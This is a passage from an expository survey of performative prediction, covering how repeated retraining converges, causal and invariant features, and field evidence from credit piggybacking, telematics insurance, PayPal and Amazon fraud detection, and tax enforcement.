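The proof compares two starting models a distance $d$ apart. Their data differ by at most $\varepsilon d$, so at any given parameter value the slopes of the average loss differ by at most $\beta\varepsilon d$. Because the loss has curvature of at least $\gamma$, the two retrained models are at most $\beta\varepsilon d/\gamma$ apart. If $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$ is below 1, each round of retraining brings the two closer, and every starting point leads to the same model.

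Suppose the model is a single number $\theta$ and the loss is $\tfrac12(\theta - z)^2$. Retraining then returns the mean of the latest data, and $\gamma = \beta = 1$. If deploying $\theta$ produces data with a mean of $1 + 0.5\,\theta$ and an unchanged spread, the sensitivity is 0.5. Starting from $\theta = 0$, repeated retraining gives 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on, converging to 2. The table compares this with other responses.

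| Mean of the data after deploying $\theta$ | Models from repeated retraining | Stable model |
|---|---|---|
| $1 + 0.5\,\theta$ | 0, 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.88, … | 2 |
| $1 - 0.5\,\theta$ | 0, 1, 0.5, 0.75, 0.63, … | 0.67 |
| $1 - \theta$ | 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, … | 0.5, never reached |
| $1 + 1.5\,\theta$ | 0, 1, 2.5, 4.75, 8.13, … | −2, ever further away |

In the first row, the stable model is also optimal, because at $\theta = 2$ the prediction equals the mean and the lender cannot affect the spread. The third row resembles what happens when a fraud team blocks a trace, sees it disappear from the frauds, drops it from the model and sees it come back. Moving only halfway to each newly trained model would fix the third case but not the fourth.

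Yes-or-no decisions break the theorem's assumptions because counting errors is not a convex loss, and applicants just below a threshold jump to it instead of moving smoothly. In the earlier example, 400 applicants have scores spread evenly from 0 to 4, and those who start at 2 or above repay. If everyone can raise their score by up to 0.5 to get a loan, a threshold of 2 causes 50 applicants who will default to gather there. Retraining moves the threshold up slightly to exclude them, and the next applicants gather at the new threshold. This continues until the threshold reaches 2.25, where half of the applicants gathered there are creditworthy and raising it further no longer reduces the recorded errors. Retraining then stops with 25 errors per 400 applicants, although a threshold of 2.5 would produce none.

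If half of the applicants at each score cannot change their score, retraining never settles on one threshold. The threshold rises gradually from 2 to just under 2.2. By then the records contain enough creditworthy applicants stuck below it that the best threshold for those records is 2 again, and the cycle restarts. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner cite a 2021 paper by Jagadeesan and colleagues for the general finding that, when the people who respond are perfectly rational, no stable model exists once some share of the population does not respond. Jagadeesan and colleagues propose modelling the responses as noisy, which removes the sudden jumps.

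Randomisation is another remedy. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) proves that a large class of ordinary learning algorithms leads to a stable mixture of models, from which the decision-maker draws at random. The proof assumes nothing about how people respond and only requires the algorithms to be "no-regret", meaning that over many rounds their average loss approaches that of the best single model in hindsight. Without randomisation, finding a stable model is in general PPAD-hard, so probably no efficient method exists.

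But these guarantees may require many deployments. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) calls the deployment costs of randomised predictors "nontrivial" and asks how many deployments stability requires. Even in the first row of the table, where each round halves the distance to the stable model, it takes seven rounds to remove 99% of that distance. A lender that waits two years for repayments in each round would need 14 years. Collecting more records before each deployment reduces the number of deployments needed. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner report that this works better when people respond strongly, while frequent small updates suit weak responses.

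### Features that would end the need to retrain

A lender could avoid the wait by using the right features. If the outcome depends on the features in the same way whichever model the lender deploys, a model that has learned this relation is already stable. Kulynych (2022), in *Causal Prediction Can Induce Performative Stability*, argues that suitable features can remove the need to adapt a model, even if the model changes its environment.

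Two versions of the abstract define those features differently. On the conference page, Kulynych defines them as features that directly affect the outcome, excluding those merely correlated with it. The published abstract instead uses a Markov blanket, a set of variables that contains all the information the other variables could give about the outcome. In a causal graph without hidden variables, the smallest such set consists of the outcome's direct causes, its direct effects and the other direct causes of those effects. The two definitions agree when none of the features are effects of the outcome, as when a lender predicts repayment from the application form, but they differ for fraud, where most features are effects.

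Consider a simple graph in which arrows run from the deployed model to the outcome's causes, from the causes to the outcome, and from the outcome to its effects, but not directly from the model to the outcome. Both definitions give a stable relation in this graph, because once the analyst knows the causes, the model carries no further information about the outcome, and also knowing the effects doesn't change that.

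When fraudsters hide a trace that the bank looks for, the causal graph gains an arrow from the model to an effect of the outcome. The outcome's direct causes still have a stable relation to it, but its effects no longer do. In the earlier example, the chance of fraud given the trace fell from 47% to 18%. Because the model is now also a cause of the trace, it belongs in the outcome's Markov blanket, and the old set of features is no longer a Markov blanket. A stable blanket avoids this problem by leaving out effects that actors can influence. If the added arrow runs from the model to the outcome, as when a high predicted risk raises the interest rate, both definitions fail unless the analyst includes the prediction among the features.

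Retraining can change a model that is too simple to express the relation between cause and outcome, even when that relation is stable. Suppose the outcome is the square of a single cause and the lender fits a straight line. If the cause is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best line has a slope of 1. If people respond by moving to values spread evenly between 1 and 2, the best slope becomes 3.

When the relation changes, retraining can correct the estimates. In the earlier example of steady jobs and unrecorded carefulness, the lender expected 92% of borrowers with steady jobs to repay, but only 89% did. Although the graph has no invariant set in this example, a model retrained on one more round of data predicts 89%, which stays right as long as later borrowers respond in the same way.

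Retraining may harm people who relied on the old model. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (2025) studies advice to rejected applicants on how to succeed next time. In its example, an employer's model favours software engineers who have a master's degree or are active on GitHub, a website for sharing code. If many applicants follow advice to get the degree, they learn something, and later models will probably still favour it. GitHub activity is easy to manipulate, so if many applicants follow advice to increase it, the refitted model may stop favouring it and reject them again.

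### Test rules as experiments

A decision-maker can learn what causes what by choosing which rules to deploy, instead of waiting for retraining to settle. Miller and colleagues had shown that finding rules that lead to improvement is at least as hard as working out the direction of causal links, which often cannot be determined from past data alone. In *Causal Strategic Linear Regression*, Shavit, Edelman and Axelrod (2020) avoid this obstacle by trying different rules, each a causal intervention, and comparing people's outcomes.

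In this model, an action $a$ changes a person's features from $x$ to $x + Ma$, where the matrix $M$ gives the effect of each action on each feature, including hidden ones. The person receives the score $\omega^\top V x$, where $\omega$ holds the rule's weights and $V$ keeps only the features the decision-maker can see. If the person maximizes this score minus an effort penalty of $\tfrac12\|a\|^2$, the best response is $a = M^\top V\omega$. The outcome is $\omega^{*\top}x$ plus noise, so $\omega^*$ holds the true causal effects of the features. The decision-maker may want the best average outcomes, the most accurate predictions or the correct values of $\omega^*$.

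Shavit and colleagues use a car insurance example to show that these aims can conflict. Only a motorcycle licence and defensive driving reduce accident costs, by one unit each, and the insurer can't see defensive driving. Minivan drivers tend to be defensive, often because they are parents. Buying a car makes people drive more defensively to protect it. Learning to ride a motorcycle helps people understand riders but also makes them more reckless. The table shows the results of giving each visible feature a weight of 1.

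| Feature that the rule rewards | Response | Reduction in accident costs |
|---|---|---|
| Owning a car | Ownership +1, defensive driving +2 | 2 |
| Driving a minivan | None | 0 |
| Motorcycle licence | Licence +1, defensive driving −2 | −1 |

Of the three features, rewarding car ownership gives the best outcomes, although owning a car does not itself prevent accidents. Minivan ownership may help with prediction. The licence is the only visible feature with a causal effect of its own, but rewarding it makes the roads more dangerous and moves the insurer's prediction in the wrong direction. An analyst who knew every visible cause would still choose badly if she ignored how people acquire the licence.

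The insurer can find the rule with the best outcomes by comparing average accident costs when it rewards nothing with the costs when it rewards each visible feature on its own. The best weights are proportional to the resulting cost reductions of 2, 0 and −1, so the insurer should reward car ownership and penalise the licence half as much. This reduces costs by 2.24 units if the weight vector has length 1. The insurer doesn't need to know the possible actions or how many features it can't see, and it can test the rules on different groups of drivers at the same time.

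The other aims are harder. When people's responses are unrelated to their starting features, the prediction error after they respond equals the error on their original features plus the error in predicting the effect of the response, plus a constant. Shavit and colleagues can minimise this total error efficiently if the ordinary predictor overestimates that effect. To estimate $\omega^*$, they need every cause to be visible and people to be able to change them all. They then choose the rule whose responses give the most informative data and run an ordinary regression on those data.

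Shavit and colleagues acknowledge that the insurer's predictions are much less accurate during the tests. The tests can also harm drivers, because testing the motorcycle licence causes extra accidents. The method works best when outcomes arrive soon after decisions, so Shavit and colleagues recommend it for short-term creditworthiness rather than long-term professional success.

### Causes that retraining reveals

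A bank may be unwilling to lend on the basis of one feature at a time to find out which features affect the outcome. *Gaming Helps! Learning from Strategic Interactions in Natural Dynamics* (Bechavod, Ligett and colleagues, 2021) shows that ordinary retraining can provide the same information. When a bank puts weight on a feature, people have a reason to change it. If the outcome changes too, the feature's link with the outcome gets stronger in the new data; otherwise it gets weaker.

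In their example, a university finds two predictors of applicants' success, their school grades and the make of car their parents drive them in to the visit day. Suppose that in the old data the two are perfectly correlated and only grades matter. A regression cannot separate their effects, and might give each a weight of one half. Some families then rent better cars, but their children do no better than their grades predict, so a regression on the combined data gives all the weight to grades.

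In the model, each person has a limited budget and changes the one feature that raises the score most per unit spent. Everyone could therefore keep changing the same feature, leaving the others untested. Bechavod and colleagues prove that if the decision-maker chooses in a particular way between models that fit the data equally well, people will eventually change every feature and the regression will recover all the true coefficients. The estimates require more data when people tend to change several features together. Unlike the insurer in the motorcycle example, this decision-maker faces no unseen changes in the causes of the outcome. Changing one feature does not affect the others, and no hidden cause distorts the regression.

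The changes also have to be real. Bechavod and colleagues point out that a student who cheats on an exam does not learn the material, so cheating provides no evidence about whether learning matters. If applicants misreport their income, a bank that learns from their responses could wrongly conclude that income has no effect on repayment.

### The deployed rule as an instrument

A decision-maker who has used several rules can sometimes learn a feature's causal effect despite hidden causes. Harris and colleagues proposed in 2022 to treat the deployed rule as an instrumental variable, which is a variable that changes a feature, is unrelated to the hidden causes and affects the outcome only through that feature. The causal effect is then the change in the average outcome divided by the change in the average feature.

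The steady-job example shows how this works. Before the lender rewarded steady jobs, 50% of borrowers had one and 77.5% of all borrowers repaid. Afterwards, 75% had one and 82.5% repaid. The estimated effect of a job is

$$\frac{82.5\% - 77.5\%}{75\% - 50\%} = 20 \text{ percentage points},$$

which is correct. Comparing borrowers with and without steady jobs in the old records gave 29 points, because careful people more often had such jobs. The lender still doesn't know who is careful, but the change of rule did not make anyone more or less careful, so carefulness cancels out.

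If the new rule also reduced interest rates, and the lower rates alone raised repayment by 2 points, the estimate would be 28 points. An economic recovery in the same months would have a similar effect, so randomly assigning rules to different branches is better than comparing one year with the next. To estimate the separate effects of ten features, a lender needs at least ten rule changes that shift the features in different combinations.

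The estimate changes when people misreport their income. When 40% of the low earners overstated their income, the share of recorded high earners rose from 50% to 70%, but overall repayment stayed at 82.5%. The estimated effect of stated income on repayment is therefore zero, even though higher true income raises repayment by 25 percentage points. That estimate is correct for a lender deciding whether to reward stated income, but it would mislead a policymaker who wants to know whether higher wages would reduce defaults.

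### Learning what the prediction itself does

If a prediction changes the outcome directly, the decision-maker has to estimate a different quantity. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues write it as

$$\mathbb{E}\big[Y \mid X = x,\ \text{do}(\hat Y = \hat y)\big],$$

the average outcome for people with features $x$ if the lender set their prediction to $\hat y$. They estimate it by training a second model that takes both the features and the recorded prediction as inputs. With this second model, a lender could work out before deployment what a new scoring formula would do to defaults.

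This method usually fails when the formula is fixed, as noted in the earlier discussion of recorded scores. Suppose the formula is $\hat y = x$ and the observed default rate is always $0.75\,x$. Interest might cause a third of these defaults, with a rate of $0.5\,x + 0.25\,\hat y$, or none of them. Both explanations fit every record the lender has or will collect under this formula. But if the lender switches to $\hat y = 0.5\,x$, the first implies a default rate of $0.625\,x$ and the second still implies $0.75\,x$.

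Scores that sort people into bands avoid the problem. If borrowers just below a cut-off have a predicted risk of 10% and those just above it 20%, and the default rate jumps by 2.5 points at the cut-off, then each point of predicted risk raises the default rate by a quarter of a point. This works only if the borrowers on the two sides are otherwise alike. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues assume that people don't change their features in response to predictions, and leave the case where they do to future work. If applicants manipulate their scores to reach the better band, those who just made it may differ from those who just missed it, and the jump then reflects this difference as well as the effect of the prediction.

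School records are less open to this problem. According to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, researchers applied the method to a system that Wisconsin uses to warn schools about pupils at risk of dropping out. If a school acts on a warning, the predicted dropout should become less likely.

Adding randomness to scores works even when the formula is simple, but some borrowers then pay more than their features justify. If each one-point increase in predicted risk raises the default rate by a quarter of a point, a random increase of 4 points causes one extra default per 100 borrowers. Smaller random changes reduce this harm, but the lender then needs many more records to detect their effect.

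### People who respond slowly or to the learning itself

Most of this theory assumes that the actors respond fully to a model before the next round of training. If the mean in the first retraining example moves only halfway to its new level each time, the models are 1, 1.25 and 1.44 instead of 1, 1.5 and 1.75. They still approach 2, but the decision-maker could see the small steps and think that retraining has almost finished.

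Delayed responses distort experiments more seriously, because people can change their car colour or their answers on a form within days but need years to get a degree or a better job. A short test measures most of the response for features that are quick to change and little of it for the others, so it may miss the improvements that a permanent rule would bring.

People may also respond to the experiment itself. Shavit and colleagues mention drivers who take a safety course to get a discount. If the course costs \$250 and the discount is \$100 a year, a driver who cares only about the money will take the course only if she expects the discount to last at least three years. If the insurer announces a one-year trial, such drivers won't take the course, so the insurer will find no effect even if the course prevents accidents.

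Shavit and colleagues assume that new people arrive in every round, and say that returning people may require different methods. Someone who will face the next model has a reason to influence the data it learns from. A fraud ring with many accounts can do this, though a single driver among thousands hardly can. In the earlier example, 17,000 of 100,000 transactions had the trace, and 8,000 of those (47%) were frauds. If the ring adds 23,000 harmless payments with the trace, the rate drops to 20%, and a bank that retrains on these records may stop blocking payments with the trace just before the ring starts using it for fraud.

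## Evidence from credit, insurance, fraud and enforcement

Most of the responses described so far came from simulations or assumptions about what people want and how much effort or money a change takes. Field data can replace some of these assumptions, but datasets that show how people changed a feature often lack the outcomes that followed. Those with good outcome data often come from a period when nobody had a reason to respond.

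### Renting a stranger's credit history

The piggybacking trade described earlier grew out of a rule meant to help married women. In the 1970s women complained to the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, that they could not get credit because lenders had reported joint accounts in their husbands' names alone. The Federal Reserve's Regulation B therefore requires lenders to report an account's history for a spouse who is authorised to use it. When that spouse applies for credit, lenders must also count the history if it is available. In practice lenders report every authorised user without marking which ones are spouses, so a scoring model has no way to separate spouses from strangers. The account's whole history appears on the user's record, even if the user was added last week.

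*Credit Where None is Due?* (Avery, Brevoort and Canner, 2010) dates the commercial trade to 2007. Buyers paid between \$1,000 and \$2,000, and the owner of a rented account could earn about \$200 a month.

Authorised-user accounts predicted repayment because people who shared a card often shared financial circumstances. A couple often lives on the same income, and one partner may run the finances of both. These circumstances affect both the shared card's record and whether either partner repays their own loans. Someone who buys authorised-user status gets the card's record without sharing the cardholder's circumstances, so the chance of repayment given the feature changes, as with the hidden causes discussed earlier.

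Avery and colleagues estimated how much a buyer could gain. They took 232,467 real credit records from June 2003, added one imaginary account to each, and recalculated the scores with a model that Federal Reserve staff had built to resemble commercial ones. The account was 16 years old, with a \$15,000 limit and no missed payments. Scores run from 0 to 100 and give a person's rank in the population. One point corresponds to about five FICO points. The table shows the average rise and the share of people who moved into a better lending segment. Subprime is the lowest segment, followed by near-prime.

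| Group | Average rise in score | Subprime borrowers who move up | Near-prime borrowers who move up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 6.9 | 27.9% | 34.9% |
| Two or fewer accounts of their own | 19.4 | 50.4% | 73.8% |
| Oldest own account under two years | 22.4 | 43.0% | 73.8% |
| Two or more delinquencies in the past two years | 5.8 | 7.9% | 3.4% |

The gain is largest for people with short or thin records, because the model has little other data on them. One good account rarely moves people with several recent delinquencies into the next segment. About 1% of people would lose points. The model scores thin records with a separate formula, and the extra account moved some people to the formula for records with serious problems.

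The imaginary account was meant to show roughly the most a buyer could gain, although Avery and colleagues also cite a report that brokers often offered limits above \$50,000. They observed no purchases, which they say are difficult or impossible to identify in credit records. Their data therefore don't show how common the practice was or how the buyers repaid. The claim that the feature misleads a lender about buyers is an inference from the arrangement itself.

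The nearest thing to outcome data is a 2007 study by the rating agency Fitch, which Avery and colleagues cite. Fitch found authorised-user accounts on the records of borrowers who had high FICO scores but defaulted on their mortgages. This is weak evidence, because 35% of the people in the Federal Reserve's sample had at least one such account. Stronger evidence would compare how many of these accounts the defaulters had with how many similar borrowers who repaid had.

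Rare purchases would also be hard to detect in repayment data. Suppose that 90% of people with a genuine authorised-user account repay, compared with 75% of otherwise similar people without one. If buyers make up 5% of those with an account and repay at 75%, a lender that still predicts 90% would overestimate each buyer's chance of repaying by 15 points, but the repayment rate for the whole group would fall only to 89.25%. The lender would need about 26,000 records from each period to detect that drop by the standard used earlier (an 80% chance of detection at the 5% level).

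### What it costs to drop the feature

An analyst who keeps only features that cause repayment would drop authorised-user accounts, since another person's payment history does not make an applicant repay. FICO, which produces the FICO score, planned to do so in 2007. *A Change in the FICO Scoring System Seals the Gap for Authorized User Accounts* (2007) predicted that the change would affect wives in particular, citing a survey in which 61% of self-described authorised users were women. The change would also hurt parents who had added their children to an account to help them build a credit history.

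Ignoring all authorised-user accounts raised a legal problem under Regulation B, which requires lenders to consider spouses' accounts. The records don't show which users are spouses, so a model that ignores all authorised users also ignores the ones the law protects. FICO then announced that its new version, FICO 08, would keep the accounts and limit the effect of tampering, so that spouses and other genuine users would still benefit. A competing score, VantageScore, leaves the accounts out. *Credit Where None Is Due?* (Canner, Brevoort and Avery, 2013), the journal version of the Federal Reserve study, calls exclusion the most widely proposed response to piggybacking.

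Avery and colleagues rebuilt their model without these accounts to see how much predictive power it would lose. They compared how well the two versions predicted repayment on new accounts opened in the second half of 2003. The table uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic, the largest gap, in percentage points, between the share of bad accounts and the share of good accounts below any one score. A higher value means the score separates the two groups better.

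| Group | KS with authorised-user accounts | KS without them |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 57.1 | 57.0 |
| Two or fewer accounts of their own | 42.7 | 40.2 |
| Three to five accounts | 51.6 | 53.6 |
| Married | 61.0 | 59.8 |
| Single | 52.9 | 53.9 |

Exclusion barely reduces the score's accuracy across the whole population, but it makes the score less accurate for people with thin records. They are also among the people who gain most from a rented account, so the lender cannot close the loophole without losing accuracy for the people it has the least other information about.

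The figures for married and single people fit the explanation based on shared circumstances. The accounts make the score more accurate for married people, who often share finances with the account's owner, and slightly less accurate for single people. The differences are small, however. Removing the accounts also improves the model for people with three to five accounts of their own, which the explanation does not predict.

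All these figures come from 2003 and 2004 records, before the brokers appeared, so they measure how useful the feature was when most authorised users presumably knew the account's owner. Purchases probably made the feature less useful after 2007, which would also reduce the loss from excluding it, but Avery and colleagues did not measure this.

Their data also weaken the original case for the rule. By 2003 married women had as many accounts in their own right as married men, about 16.7 on average. Rebuilding the model without authorised-user accounts lowered the scores of married women who had such accounts by only 0.3 points on average.

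### Drivers under observation

Piggybacking exploits a feature that does not cause the outcome. Telematics insurance uses a device or phone app to record how a customer drives, and *Can Telematics Improve Driving Style?* (2023) argues that driving behaviour is causally related to crashes, whereas older pricing variables such as age and gender are mostly proxies. Age is a debatable example, since inexperience affects how people drive. Insurers also record how customers use the app, but this data is easier to game because a customer can open the app more often without driving any better.

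An insurer that records driving behaviour seems to measure a cause of the outcome, as the theory recommends, but it may record the behaviour for only a limited time and then use it to judge the customer's later risk. Lee, Li and Liu (2025), in *The Role of Monitoring Effect in Risk Classification*, tested this case using a year-long randomised field experiment by an insurer and a large Asian car rental firm. Drivers braked and accelerated less harshly while the firm monitored them, and the riskiest drivers changed the most.

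How much drivers change their behaviour while monitored depends on the trait that the insurer wants to measure. A uniform response, as in the model by Björkegren and colleagues in which everyone has the same gaming ability, would have been easy to correct. Suppose five drivers have between 2 and 10 harsh events per 100 kilometres, and each halves their number while monitored. The average falls from 6 to 3. An insurer that knows about the average drop adds 3 to every reading.

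| Driver | Usual harsh events | Harsh events while monitored | Insurer's corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| B | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| C | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| D | 8 | 4 | 7 |
| E | 10 | 5 | 8 |

The drivers stay in the same order, but an insurer that charges in proportion to the last column charges driver A twice as much as it should and driver E 20% too little. Doubling each reading would give the right figures, but the insurer can know this only if it has seen how the size of the change depends on usual driving. Lee and colleagues suggest pilot studies to find this out. Real readings also contain chance variation, which doubling would magnify. If monitoring narrows the gap between good and bad drivers, a month of records is weaker evidence of which kind of driver a customer is.

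*The Role of Monitoring Effect in Risk Classification* reports that a firm that corrects for monitoring but overlooks this correlation can more than double its rate of misclassified drivers, and then does worse than a firm that uses only traditional customer profiles. In that case, proxies that drivers could not change were more useful than a cause of risk that they changed while being monitored. A firm that accounts for the correlation could use the monitored data to improve on the profiles.

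The relation between a driver's usual style and the recorded behaviour changed. A driver who brakes gently for a month really is driving more gently that month, so the record is accurate and the link between driving and crashes can stay the same. But the recorded month is no longer representative of the months that follow. After the firm switched off the devices, most drivers kept some of their better habits, but others drove more riskily than before.

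Jin and Vasserman (2021), in *Buying Data from Consumers*, studied a voluntary monitoring programme at a US car insurer. They found that safer drivers were more likely to opt in, and that those who did became 30% safer while they were monitored. During that period, this is improvement as defined earlier, because true risk falls along with measured risk.

When drivers choose whether to be monitored, a difference in claims can reflect both who signed up and how monitoring changed their driving. Suppose drivers who decline monitoring have a 10% chance of a claim, and those who accept it would have had an 8% chance without it. If monitoring makes the second group 30% safer, its rate drops to 5.6%. The two groups now differ by 4.4 points, of which 2 come from who signed up and 2.4 from changed driving. An insurer that attributes the whole gap to monitoring will overestimate how much it would reduce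 claims among everyone else. If the insurer instead assumes the monitored customers were always this safe, it will undercharge them once monitoring ends and their old habits return. Random assignment in the rental experiment removes this ambiguity, though people may drive a rented car differently from their own.

### Fraud detection at PayPal and Amazon

Fraud teams have large datasets and fast-moving opponents, so invariance methods should suit them. Zhan's *Stable Fraud Detection via Batch Balancing*, a PayPal project advised by the economist Susan Athey, uses a related method called stable learning. Zhan assumes that the mix of transactions differs between regions, periods and populations, while the function that links features to fraud changes less. The method reweights the training records so that the features no longer correlate with one another, then fits an ordinary logistic regression.

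For example, suppose that new accounts are riskier than old ones and tend to buy at night. Of 100 transactions, 40 come from new accounts at night, 40 from old accounts by day, 10 from new accounts by day and 10 from old accounts at night. If the analyst counts each of the last 20 transactions four times, all four groups are the same size, and the hour no longer predicts the age of the account. A correctly specified regression on both features would separate their effects without reweighting. Reweighting helps when the model has the wrong form, such as a straight line fitted to a curve. Such a model may rely on the hour to make up for its poor fit to account age, and it would then predict less accurately in a region where new accounts buy by day.

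Zhan applied the method to buyer data with 625 features from PayPal transactions in 2018. Balancing the whole dataset at once would have taken too much computation, so the method calculates weights for one batch of records at a time and keeps the average feature values consistent between batches. The baseline is the same logistic regression without weights.

This design addresses covariate shift. But if fraudsters hide a trace that the model relies on, the relationship between features and fraud also changes, and reweighting the old records cannot reproduce that change. The 2018 records also could not show how fraudsters would have reacted to the balanced model, because other models were deciding which transactions to decline. Declined transactions normally have no fraud label, which is the selective-labels problem again.

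Amazon researchers took almost the opposite approach. *ProFraudGuard* (Singh, Kumar and Nagarajan, 2026) describes a system that screens new business accounts at registration, when little more than a business name and an email address is available. Applicants choose both freely, so keeping only the features fraudsters cannot alter would leave almost nothing. The system instead tries to prepare for the alterations.

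A language model writes fake registrations. Its reward rises when the detector gives a registration a low risk score and when the registration differs from earlier ones, and falls when the registration merely imitates a legitimate business. The detector then trains on real records and the generated registrations, with every generated one labelled as fraud. Training alternates between the two for six rounds. In the early rounds, the detector's performance fell by almost 11% on one measure, but it later recovered and exceeded its starting level.

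Singh and colleagues tested three detectors on about 18,000 investigator-labelled registrations from a later month. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are fraudulent. The last column gives the area under the precision–recall curve, which summarises precision over all cut-offs and equals 1 for a perfect detector.

| Training data | Precision in the riskiest 10% | Area under the curve |
|---|---|---|
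| Two years of historical records | 0.86 | 0.47 |
| With attacks from a fixed generator added | 0.83 | 0.38 |
| With attacks from a generator that learns from the detector | 0.91 | 0.59 |

The riskiest 10% contains about 1,800 registrations, so the best detector found roughly 90 more frauds there than the first. The fixed generator made the detector worse, which Singh and colleagues attribute to badly formatted and repetitive examples, so generated attacks are not useful in themselves. Part of the final gain may come from fresher data, because the second and third detectors were trained on recent registrations that were not in the first detector's training data.

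Over one week, the system uncovered 21.51% more fraud than earlier systems had caught. The detector trained only on historical records accounts for 18.46 points of this, and the adversarial training for the other 3.05. The reported 17.6% gain in annual savings is an estimate from offline analysis.

The test uses real fraudsters, unlike Horowitz and Rosenfeld's simulated card fraud, but the fraudsters in that month were responding to the systems Amazon was running then. In the notation used earlier, the records come from $D(f_{\text{old}})$, and the quantity of interest is the error on $D(f_{\text{new}})$. The generator substitutes for fraudsters' response to the new detector, which the records don't contain. It searches for the detector's weak points, whereas a fraudster wants an account he can make money from, so its changes may differ from his.

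Lv and colleagues also combined real records with invented responses, in a case study of email spam that used real emails and a formula for how spammers altered them. Repeated retraining needed rapidly increasing amounts of time and new examples as the simulated spammers changed tactics more often. Supplying altered examples to a pretrained model without retraining it needed much less of both. The result is useful for comparing the time and data the two defences need, but the study assumes how real spammers would react to either.

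### Separating drift from a response

A detector's accuracy usually declines over time, but evasion is only one possible cause. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of 84 works on predictions that alter what they predict, distinguishes external changes from those the model causes. An ageing hospital population is an external change. If a hospital acts on a model's prediction that a patient is likely to return, the resulting drop in readmissions is a change the model caused. Both kinds of change appear in the records as a difference between an earlier and a later period.

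In malware detection, adaptation to the detector is hard to separate from other changes. An analyst can treat each year's programs as an environment and train a detector for invariance across the years. But programs change from year to year because developers adopt new tools, criminals pursue new aims, and some authors alter their programs to avoid detection.

Harmless programs can serve as a comparison group. Suppose a trait appears in 60% of malicious programs and 20% of harmless ones, and the analyst has equal numbers of both. The next table compares two possible second years.

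| | Year 1 | Year 2 after a platform update | Year 2 after evasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious programs with the trait | 60% | 30% | 30% |
| Harmless programs with the trait | 20% | 10% | 20% |
| Chance of malice with the trait | 75% | 75% | 60% |
| Chance of malice without the trait | 33% | 44% | 47% |

The update makes the trait rarer in both groups, whereas evasion makes it rarer only among malicious programs. In either case, an invariance test with enough data rejects the trait, which is correct for those two years. A new kind of malware without the trait would produce the same figures as the last column, so the comparison doesn't prove evasion. An analyst who also knows when each detector came into use and which features it relied on can check whether the trait became rarer only after a detector started to penalise it.

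The opposite mistake is more dangerous. A trait may have stayed the same for five years only because no detector used it, like car colour in the insurance example. Training for invariance would then give that trait more weight.

The PayPal and Amazon comparisons also mix drift with response, which limits what they can show. If a model does better in a later month or another region, the result reflects everything that changed, including the response to older systems. The rental-car experiment is more informative about responses because drivers were randomly chosen for monitoring, so outside changes affected both groups alike.

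### Enforcement and the cases nobody inspects

None of the field measurements above comes from taxpayers, inspected firms or money launderers. The closest case is Medicare upcoding, which weakens the link between a recorded diagnosis and actual illness. In Medicare, the government has a comparison group of patients whose diagnosis codes nobody gains from inflating.

Most enforcement agencies lack such a comparison group, and their inspection results may not show that people have adapted to the inspection rule. Suppose a tax office inspects every firm that reports revenue above 5 million. Before the rule, 1,000 firms report slightly less than that and 1,000 slightly more, and 10% of the returns in each group are false. Once firms learn the rule, a representative 400 of those above the line understate their revenue to get below it.

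| | Before the rule | After the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Firms just above the line | 1,000 | 600 |
| False returns among them | 10% | 10% |
| Firms just below the line | 1,000 | 1,400 |
| False returns among them | 10% | 36% |

The office inspects only the firms above the line, and the false-return rate in its records is 10% both before and after the rule. A test on these records would find no change in the relation between reported revenue and false returns, even though the rule has raised the number of false returns in the two groups from 200 to 560. Reported revenue used to be unrelated to honesty in this range, but firms that report low revenue are now more likely to have filed a false return.

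Something happened, since 1,400 firms now sit just below the line and 600 just above it, but the counts alone don't explain why. A firm can also stay below the line by actually selling less, in which case its return is truthful. To find out whether reported revenue still means what it did before, the office would have to inspect a random sample of firms on both sides, just as a lender would have to approve some applicants at random.

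With money laundering, the agency may not learn the truth even about the cases it investigates. A tax inspector can often establish what a firm earned, but a laundering investigator who finds no crime may have examined either an innocent customer or a careful launderer. If launderers who adapt to the rules are also better at avoiding detection when investigated, the labels understate how much their adaptation has made the features less predictive.

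### No test of a deployed invariant model

None of the studies discussed here put an invariance-trained model into use, let the people it scored respond, and then measured its errors. Nastl and Hardt tested IRM and similar methods on real people, but those people were not responding to the model. In Kenya, researchers randomly assigned rules to people who could game them, but the rules relied on measurements of how hard manipulation was, not on invariance. The telematics experiment randomised monitoring but not the pricing model. The claim that invariance protects a decision-maker against gaming therefore rests on proofs and simulations. The field evidence mostly shows how particular features can fail.

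A new credit score could be tested if lenders adopted it at different times. An analyst could compare later repayment among people who applied in the same months, some under the old score and some under the new one. For piggybacking, the analyst would have to account for buyers who seek out lenders that still use the old score, and for credit records that do not show which accounts are rented.
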